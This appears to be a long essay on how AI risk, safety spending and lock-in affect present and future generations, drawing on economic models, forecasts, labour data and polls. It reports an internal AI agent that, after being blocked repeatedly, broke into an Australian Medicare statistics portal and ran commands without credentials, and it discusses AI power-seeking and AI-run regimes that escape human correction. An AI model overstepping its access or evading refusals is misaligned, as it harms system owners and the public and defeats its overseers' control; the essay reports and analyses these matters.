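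In the slides for another talk, Jones (2025) explains that people need more years to enjoy what they already have, not a third iPhone. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply less risk-averse than other people.

The acceptable level of risk is much higher if AI also improves medicine. In a second version of the model, people face a single risk at the start and then live with AI permanently. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth, but up to 29 percent if it also halves the death rate. With a coefficient of 3, the limit rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and because people care about their total chance of dying, whether from AI or from cancer. Bostrom's high thresholds rest on the same reasoning.

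Giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk from AI in Jones's model. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in one case. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too and a utilitarian adds up all their extra years.

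But in this model people must adopt AI now or never. If they could wait for a safer version, later generations would lose almost nothing from the delay, and the argument for accepting a 91 percent risk on their behalf would fail. Jones lists delay among the model's omissions.

His first model also assumes that the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, because stopping no longer meant giving up all growth.

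### Why richer and poorer people would choose differently

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so a gamble that is attractive to a poor person can be foolish for a rich one. The poor have more to gain and less to lose, as with Bostrom's launch dates.

By Jones's equations, with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. Offered 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, this person should run the AI for more than eleven years and accept a total risk of about 11 percent. The average American should accept a total risk of 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average already values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, above the cutoff of ten, and should never run the AI. These results assume that growth reaches rich and poor equally.

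The equations fail for the poorest people because they give a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average. A large part of humanity lives on less than that. Jones notes that a year of life can hardly be worth less than the consumption it contains. His model therefore gives the direction of the difference between rich and poor countries, but not its size.

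Poorer people put a lower value on a year of life relative to what they consume, so the formula also implies that they should spend a smaller share of their income on safety. If the world set its safety budget this way, the rich would pay more and the poor would have to accept more danger than the rich would choose.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the method American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

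That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each at only $7 million, the low end of the official range, and discount the total over ten years at 7 percent a year, the highest rate the guidance prescribes. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if it counted only them. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of half a percentage point is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

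Their argument supports spending on AI safety, but not on Jones's scale. Most of the package goes to pandemic defence, and they allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. That is about $1 billion a year, compared with more than $310 billion a year for Jones's 1 percent of GDP. Their other figures are little help in judging whether AI research could make good use of three hundred times as much money.

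### Guesses about the risk

Nobody has measured the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones supports his 1 percent figure by citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley build on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent.

Other forecasters give much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI by 2050 at 0.03 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 1.1 percent. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project by the institute, in which people who disagreed about AI discussed the question together. The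 worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Jones's model recommends spending roughly a tenth of GDP with the experts' figure and nothing with the superforecasters' figure, because 0.03 percent is far below the cutoff of 0.24 percent. The two groups' track records don't settle which figure to use. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall.

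The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid and 0.08 percent if it is slow. By 2050 the figures are 5 and 1 percent. But the survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so one person's risk of dying in it could be as little as a tenth of these numbers. That would put even the 2030 figure for rapid progress below Jones's cutoff.

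The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the reasoning behind the high estimates. Many people fear that AI systems will seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that money is useful for almost any goal too, yet few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. He argues that the leading arguments don't show what they would need to, which is that AI systems will want power so much that they would accept the permanent defeat of humanity to get it. He adds that language models already understand why some ways of reaching a goal are unacceptable. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

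A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad's main point is stronger, but it concerns what the arguments have established, while Jones needs only a risk of about one in four hundred. Someone who finds the arguments unconvincing but not absurd might still put the risk above that level.

### Whether the money would help

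Even a large risk justifies no spending if money can't reduce it. Jones more or less freely chooses a value for how effectively spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good data on it. Companies in a race may also ignore what safety researchers find, a problem Jones describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

The first dollars may also do more than Jones's model implies. Shulman and Thornley put world spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, based on a 2020 estimate. Spending has certainly changed since then, but if it is still small, the cheapest and most useful measures may remain undone. The tournament results support this too, since even the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different threats to humanity.

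### What counting the unborn adds

Jones also includes a modest concern for the future by adding one future population the size of today's and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. This raises optimal spending in the baseline case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Across the simulations, the average rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33 to 15 percent.

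An impersonal view would count far more people. The table adds a third case that puts the trillion future people from the discussion of Bostrom into Jones's baseline equations at the same value per life.

| Future people counted | Share of GDP each year for ten years | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| As many as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| A trillion | about 70% | about 0.50% |

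No democracy would spend 70 percent of its GDP on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley make the same objection to what they call a strong longtermist policy, which assumes it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They argue that such a policy could mean heavy taxes on consumption and cuts to Social Security and medical care, and that voters would throw out any government that tried it.

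They also argue that such a policy would reduce the risk only slightly more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test. Measures also overlap, so one removes less risk once another is in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

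The table supports Shulman and Thornley on the risk itself, since raising spending from 16 to 70 percent of GDP lowers it by only about another sixth of a percentage point. But with a trillion lives at stake, that reduction saves about 1.6 billion lives in expectation. On the impersonal view this is an enormous gain, so their second argument works only for people who don't fully accept that view. Their first argument, that voters would never allow such spending, applies either way.

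Shulman and Thornley account for future generations through what citizens are willing to pay to act on their moral beliefs. If each American gave $5 a year on average to protect later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for the living, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization. They think longtermists could persuade people to give more, and cite a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences.

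If the risk is as low as the superforecasters think, the living and the unborn disagree about even the first dollar of safety spending. In Jones's model, spending is then justified only if people also count a future population at least two and a half times the size of today's. If the risk is near 1 percent, someone who spoke only for living Americans and someone who spoke only for the unborn would both vote for every increase up to about 16 percent of GDP and disagree only beyond that.

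## AI decisions that later generations could not undo

Living people and future generations mostly share an interest in safety spending. Their interests could conflict over lock-in, because AI might keep one generation's rules in force for centuries.

### How regimes end, and what AI would change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list reasons past governments failed to last, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, rebellion, and new technologies that favour people with different values. They then ask which of these would still matter after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

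After a constitution's founders die, nobody can ask them how it applies to a case they never imagined. An AGI that had learned their views in detail could answer such questions. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The stored views need not decay. If each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given spot, the majority reading of three copies is wrong there about three times in a million, and that of five copies about once in a hundred million. These rates hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

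Past rulers also needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order or join a coup. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), point out that heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, which loyal AI could replace. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with a copy.

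The copies would not age either, though it is unclear how much that matters. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, replacing the human coalition would prolong a regime far more than keeping its leader alive would.

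A regime can also change because its officials gradually stop believing in it, and AI systems that learn from experience might drift in the same way. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a regime could guard against this by resetting the systems often and running an untouched copy of the original to judge hard cases. A regime that feared drift enough could also ban research or philosophy that tended to cause it.

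These methods don't stop a foreign army. The argument therefore assumes that one institution already dominates the world, or that defence has become much easier than attack. It also assumes that people can give AI precise goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The three authors are confident about storage and holding off rivals, and less sure about giving AI precise goals.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To last indefinitely, the government's chance of losing power must fall fast enough from one stage to the next. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving every stage, it has only a 35 percent chance of getting through ten of them, which would take about 10,000 years.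 If its chance of failing starts at 10 percent and halves each time, it has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would keep making power safer to hold, which evidence from past regimes cannot settle.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people fairly well largely because these institutions need people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and competition pushes each firm and government to replace people whether or not anyone wants the overall result.

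Their closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income. Its rulers have less need to consult citizens because they have less need to tax them. The comparison suggests only a tendency. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, but it had strong institutions beforehand and still relies on its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities. Redistribution guards against absolute disempowerment but can worsen relative disempowerment, because citizens who live on government payments rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

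### Three generations under one charter

The table's example is a rich democracy where wages make up 60 percent of income, roughly labour's share of the US economy for the past century. A flat tax takes the same proportion of all income. The other figures in the table are invented, and all amounts are per citizen, with today's total income set at 100.

| | Today | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
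|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Wages | 60 | 120 | 32 | 0 |
| Payment from the state | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 30% | 2% | 0% |

In the first generation, AI makes workers more productive before it replaces them, so wages double. Then a cyberattack cuts power to hospitals for weeks, and voters approve a security charter that puts an AI system in charge of the police, the army and the grid and has it block any law that conflicts with the charter's principles. Parliament must renew the charter every 25 years. Most of these voters gain high wages, better medicine, safety and rules they like. The losers are the minority who voted no and the workers whose jobs disappear first.

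By the second generation, wages have collapsed and everyone lives mainly on a state payment more than three times the old average wage. Elections continue, but they resemble the politics that Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, described to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The candidate who offers the nicest "material sops" wins, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. When the charter comes up for renewal, parliament renews it because no human police officers or engineers are left who could take over. A general strike would once have cut off 60 percent of the state's revenue, but now only 2 percent. This generation is richer than any before it but has lost its bargaining power, and the few people who direct the system gain most.

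In the third generation, most people think the charter is wrong about something important, such as who owns the machines or whether digital minds have rights, and they vote to amend it. The system consults the original copy, which finds that the amendment violates the founding principles. There are no human soldiers to refuse orders, the state would lose nothing from a strike, and it could use surveillance to stop a revolt before it grew. The payment is still 200 because nobody in power has needed to raise it, so citizens receive about 3 percent of an economy that has quadrupled since their parents' time.

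These people are still twice as rich as the average citizen today, and they are safer. But the charter denies them most of the wealth they might have shared in and the power to decide how to live. The owners' heirs gain, and people the founders never met must live by the founders' preferences.

### Whether the living would suffer too

Many AI-enabled seizures of power would be terrible for people alive at the time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost everyone would lose any meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. Some of the damage has already begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found features that support authoritarian rule, such as centralised mass data and weak oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. The systems did not have to be advanced or accurate to support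 such rule.

The interests of future generations add little to the case for preventing a coup, because living people already have strong reasons to resist one and can use courts, newspapers and elections to do so. Most of the charter's first voters benefit from it, so it is a clearer conflict between generations, and ordinary politics is less likely to prevent it.

Longer lives would blur this distinction. If medicine improves as much as Bostrom supposes, people alive at the founding could still be voting or ruling when the third generation grows up. MacAskill worries that the same people could then hold power indefinitely. But someone who expects to live under a constitution for 1,400 years has a selfish reason to keep it open to amendment.

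### Predictions of permanence

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would stop values from changing. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last almost forever, yet their values change greatly. He adds that software can be copied forever but "consistently rots". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a related problem with gradual disempowerment, which is that the main scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while the human society around it loses control.

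Evidence from today's AI gives Hanson some support. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users gain power, cites a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models generally favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. A system whose political leanings change with the language of the question would be unreliable at upholding a constitution. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, adds that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that making behaviour persist through many such generations would presumably be harder than controlling a single generation.

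MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't guarantee more of it, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that change can stop. A better reply is based on what causes change. Firms and nations change largely because new people take them over and competitors press on them, and a dominant institution run by copies of one AI would face neither. Even if AI never becomes reliable enough to run such an institution, later people may not get their freedom back. Finnveden and his co-authors think the likely alternative is a world run by AI with goals that nobody chose.

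The worry applies even if the charter isn't permanent. For someone who lives and dies under it, a regime that lasts a century is as inescapable as one that lasts a million years. If the charter has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it will last a century on average, and there is a 47 percent chance that it will still be in force after 75 years.

Anyone who predicts such a regime still has to explain why the usual remedies would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about concentrated power, which is not by itself permanent disempowerment. In the charter example, the remedies fail because nobody kept the people and skills needed to replace the system. A country that kept them might be able to reverse the same vote.

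### What it costs to keep choices reversible

Economists have a standard argument for avoiding commitments that cannot be undone. *Metis AI* (2026) traces it to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that when the results of an irreversible decision are uncertain, being able to act differently after learning more has value.

In an example with invented numbers, a permanent charter gives each generation 10 units of security. A renewable one gives 7, because each review creates an opening for enemies. There is a 20 percent chance that the charter will have become harmful by the third generation, in which case the people living under it lose 40 units.

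The first generation prefers the permanent charter, which is worth 10 to them, over the renewable one, which is worth 7. For the third generation, the permanent charter is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. The renewable one is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, because they can drop it if it turns out badly. The founders would give up some value to keep the charter renewable and their grandchildren would benefit, much as with cutting carbon emissions.

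Even the third generation would prefer permanence if the chance of harm were smaller or the difference in security were larger. If a single lapse in a ban on engineered plagues could kill everyone, later generations should also want the ban to be very hard to repeal.

MacAskill and his co-author Assadi describe such a trade-off in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Terrorists can build weapons capable of killing everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable. Someone who counts all future lives should refuse, since a certain loss of 5 percent is worse than a 1 percent chance of losing everything. But the government would save about 80 million people alive today in expectation, and those who hardly minded its controls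 would want it. (The 5 percent is an assumption. If the loss were below 1 percent, the future would be better off with the government too.)

Hanson's most serious objection is that a central power strong enough to stop everyone else from locking in their values could lock in its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about technical safeguards, since a method for permanently fixing good principles in AI would work equally well for bad ones. This risk is a strong reason not to create a world authority to keep the future open, but a much weaker objection to limits that each country or company puts on its own systems.

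Researchers have proposed several such limits. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties, especially on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space, should lapse unless governments reauthorise them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set period and that independent boards be able to revoke their authorisation. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, would rather make institutions "better at getting better" than design ideal ones for the distant future.

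The charter had a renewal clause, however, and it failed because parliament had nothing to replace the system with. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on who controls AI systems, emphasises practical alternatives for this reason, such as moving to another provider or returning to a simpler process. For the charter, that would mean training human police and engineers whom the country hardly needs, and having them run things regularly to keep their skills. The expense would look wasteful until people wanted to change course.

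### Later people who could complain

Lock-in would leave perhaps billions of later people to object to it, whereas extinction would leave none. Someone who sees no loss in lives that never begin can still care about lock-in, because it affects how people live once they exist. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

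Lock-in can benefit later generations as well as harm them, whereas extinction could benefit them only if their lives would have been bad. A permanent ban on slavery, for example, would protect them. Finnveden et al. suggest an institution that could be changed only in approved ways, such as by democratic vote. A founding generation could then protect elections without also fixing who owns the machines.

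The non-identity problem makes it harder to say whom the founders wronged, since the third generation would probably not have been born without the charter. But the third generation can also object to how the system treats them now. A child born into slavery might never have existed if slavery had been abolished earlier, yet the people who keep her enslaved still wrong her. In the same way, whoever maintains the charter against the wishes of the people living under it wrongs them, even if they would not have been born without it.

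That complaint does not apply to the founders, who may be dead. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that people who will probably exist already have claims on us as "expected persons", and that we wrong them as soon as we disregard those claims, even if someone later prevents the harm. On this view, founders who voted to make the charter permanent for a trivial gain would have done wrong even if their children managed to repeal it. Floris mainly answers the objection that nobody can owe duties to people who do not exist yet, so the puzzle about identity remains. He also thinks that distant future people have weaker claims than the living, other things being equal, so a founding generation in real danger could sometimes put its own safety first.

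Even the living victims of a dictatorship might not object to it. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced AI could choose the preferences of the people and digital minds that come after them, and that most of their subjects would sincerely support the dictatorship.

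## Who takes the risks and who takes the gains among people alive today

A locked-in regime would harm people its founders will never meet, but most of the harm AI does now falls on living people, and other living people profit from the systems that cause it. Many critics of the industry therefore see AI risk as mainly a conflict among people alive today. They think workers, bystanders and countries without their own AI companies need protection, and that an official who spoke for the unborn would be working on the wrong problem.

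### Young workers in exposed jobs

The labour market offers the best data so far on who gains and who loses from AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees between them from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

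Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Meanwhile, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

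Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or rose where people use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge gained through practice more useful.

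Some economists doubt that AI is responsible for worsening job prospects in exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in these occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and did not keep rising from 2023 to 2025. If AI were taking the jobs, the damage should have grown as more firms adopted it. The paper attributes much of the rise to the wider economy, and its estimate of ChatGPT's effect depends on whether it accounts for interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that higher rates reduce hiring in general but do not explain well why it fell so much more for beginners in exposed jobs. The hiring gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

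The two findings are partly compatible, because unemployment risk mostly concerns people who had work and lost it, while the shortfall among the young comes from people whom firms never hired. The Stanford team's checks reveal a more serious problem. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. The adjustment for college graduates might remove a false effect or part of a true one, since AI may be best at what colleges teach. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused it.

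Jobs have not disappeared across the economy. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that young people are finding it harder to start careers in some occupations, and that AI is probably part of the reason.

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the gains go to employers, customers and experienced staff, and the losses go to people in their early twenties. In Bostrom's model, the young already have more reason than the old to want a later launch, and the job market may give them another. But a graduate who can't find a first job is alive today, knows what has happened to her, and can vote, protest or campaign about it.

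### A developer's gamble

The same decision can be a better bet for an AI company than for the public. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can release a model now or spend another year testing it. Early release is worth $10 billion, split equally between the company and its customers, but it also brings some chance of an accident, such as an agent disabling payment systems for weeks, that would do $200 billion of damage. The company would lose $20 billion of that through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

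| | Gain from early release | Loss if the accident happens | Average result at a 10% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $5 billion | $20 billion | +$3 billion | 25% |
| Everyone else | $5 billion | $180 billion | −$13 billion | 2.8% |
| Everyone together | $10 billion | $200 billion | −$10 billion | 5% |

At any risk between 5 and 25 percent, the company gains by releasing the model while the world as a whole loses. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or dishonest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have even less reason to invest in safety when a harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

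Competition makes the company willing to take a larger risk. Suppose that waiting would also lose it $3 billion of existing business to a rival. Early release would then be worth $8 billion to the company, and it would accept a risk of up to 40 percent. The rival has the same incentive. But the extra $3 billion only moves from one company to another, so the highest risk worth taking for everyone together is still 5 percent.

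In a laboratory version of such a race, people took large risks even when they would bear the consequences themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and let them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more, but it carried a risk to the player who made it. Participants often chose it at every level of risk, and they were not significantly more careful when the risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach 60. Winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers. A game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that a race can produce danger even when competitors cannot pass the harm to outsiders.

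*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) combines the two forces in one model. Each company wants to arrive first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When three companies race, they get through takeoff, the period when AI improves very rapidly, in 18 months. A common rule on how much each may devote to research would stretch that to 69 months. The model is illustrative, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but it allows a comparison of remedies:

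- If racing at full speed brings a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, ending the contest would by itself remove 69 percent of the extra danger that racing adds over the common rule. The paper's averages imply that making each company count the whole danger it creates, while the contest continued, would remove about 80 percent.
- If the chance is 75 percent, the contest matters more. Ending it would remove over 90 percent of the extra danger, while making companies count the whole danger would remove somewhat more than 60 percent.

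A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's owners too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race of this kind, in which the danger falls equally on all the competitors instead of on outsiders. But even when the owners share the danger, they decide to take the risk without the consent of everyone else it threatens. A founder might accept a 5 percent chance of dying in return for a fortune and a place in history. The same choice would impose 400 million expected deaths on a world of 8 billion people, most of whom would get neither.

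### What Americans want

Polls suggest that the American public would choose a slower pace than the companies have. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too fast". Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither.

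The wording of a question can change survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compared five surveys that recruited people at random and asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative than positive views. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

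Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. They are all old enough to vote, so politicians have a reason to address their concern.

These polls measure how much people worry about AI better than they measure what people would give up to slow it down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might change her mind if a slower pace delayed a treatment she needed. The polls also cover only one country, though American companies' decisions affect many others.

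### The breach of an Australian government website

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research spending on medicine, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, after failing to get unpublished data from another government agency. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

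At a press conference in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been blocked repeatedly and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Investigators had found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

The government learned of the breach about twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the event, during a review of billions of past runs. The company waited another four weeks, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, and it used an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Government staff did not see the email for about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for nine days.

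Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's delay in giving notice and the way it did so were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Support has grown for the dedicated AI safety law that the government plans for 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers a week later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had botched its handling of the incident.

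The breach seems to have done little damage, so it is weak evidence of how much harm such agents can do, but it is better evidence of who carries the risk. OpenAI gained whatever it learned from running the agent, while Australians bore a danger they had not agreed to and did not know about. They can't vote for OpenAI's directors or for the American officials who regulate the company. Their conflict with OpenAI is still between living people, though, and Albanese could call Altman on their behalf.

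### Whether talk of future people is a distraction

Some ethicists think AI ethics should focus on the harms AI already causes. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that talk of human extinction "sells too well". They say biased algorithms, invasions of privacy, misinformation and lost creative work look trivial beside the end of humanity, so they drop out of the discussion. They accept that trillions of future people would count, but argue that ethics is more than arithmetic and that people alive now should first be able to lead minimally good lives. They also object that longtermists tend to accept existing economic institutions uncritically, and that investors then fund philosophers to study distant threats while a few technology companies gather power. They would start with the communities that AI already harms and let those people help design the remedies.

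This argument treats fear of extinction as concern for the future, although extinction within the next few decades would kill the same people whom Jecker and colleagues want to protect. The disagreement may also be less about whose interests count than it appears. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, and found that their disputes about extinction came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are a narrow group, though, and few of them speak for the communities that Jecker and colleagues have in mind.

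The polls give some evidence that concern for workers and concern about control of AI don't displace each other. In Labow's report, about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. If each share is 80 percent, at least 60 percent must want both. But the two concerns may still compete for research money and lawmakers' time, which are limited.

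Another common reply is that the same safety measures help with both kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks, and then reassess them assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective precautions. The expected severity of all 24 fell, but the experts still gave each one more than a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10 percent. The experts judged the precautions as a package, so the results don't prove that any single measure reduces every risk.

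The reply works well for agents that escape control. Monitoring good enough to catch the Medicare agent in June instead of August would also help catch a far more dangerous one, and a duty to report incidents quickly would help with both. But the reply works badly for harms that come from how people use or own AI. Containment does not help graduates find their first jobs or stop employers from buying biased software. Jecker and colleagues are right that those harms need separate attention.

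### Remedies that living people can use

Liability would make a company pay for the damage it causes. If the company in the example had to cover the full $200 billion, it would accept a risk of at most 2.5 percent, or 4 percent with a rival close behind. Both limits are below the 5 percent that is best for everyone combined, because the company would pay for all the harm but keep only half the gain. If the company were worth only $50 billion, it couldn't pay more than that, and its limits would rise to 10 and 16 percent. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the difference. Liability also fails when victims can't trace the harm or when a disaster leaves nobody to sue.

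Licensing suits very large harms better, because a regulator can refuse permission before they happen. The experts' study compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is also the most exposed group and engineers and manufacturers are mainly responsible for preventing harm. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push companies towards the public's interest, but for AI these are weak or missing. A licence that checked only safety would still let companies race. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies, for example, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

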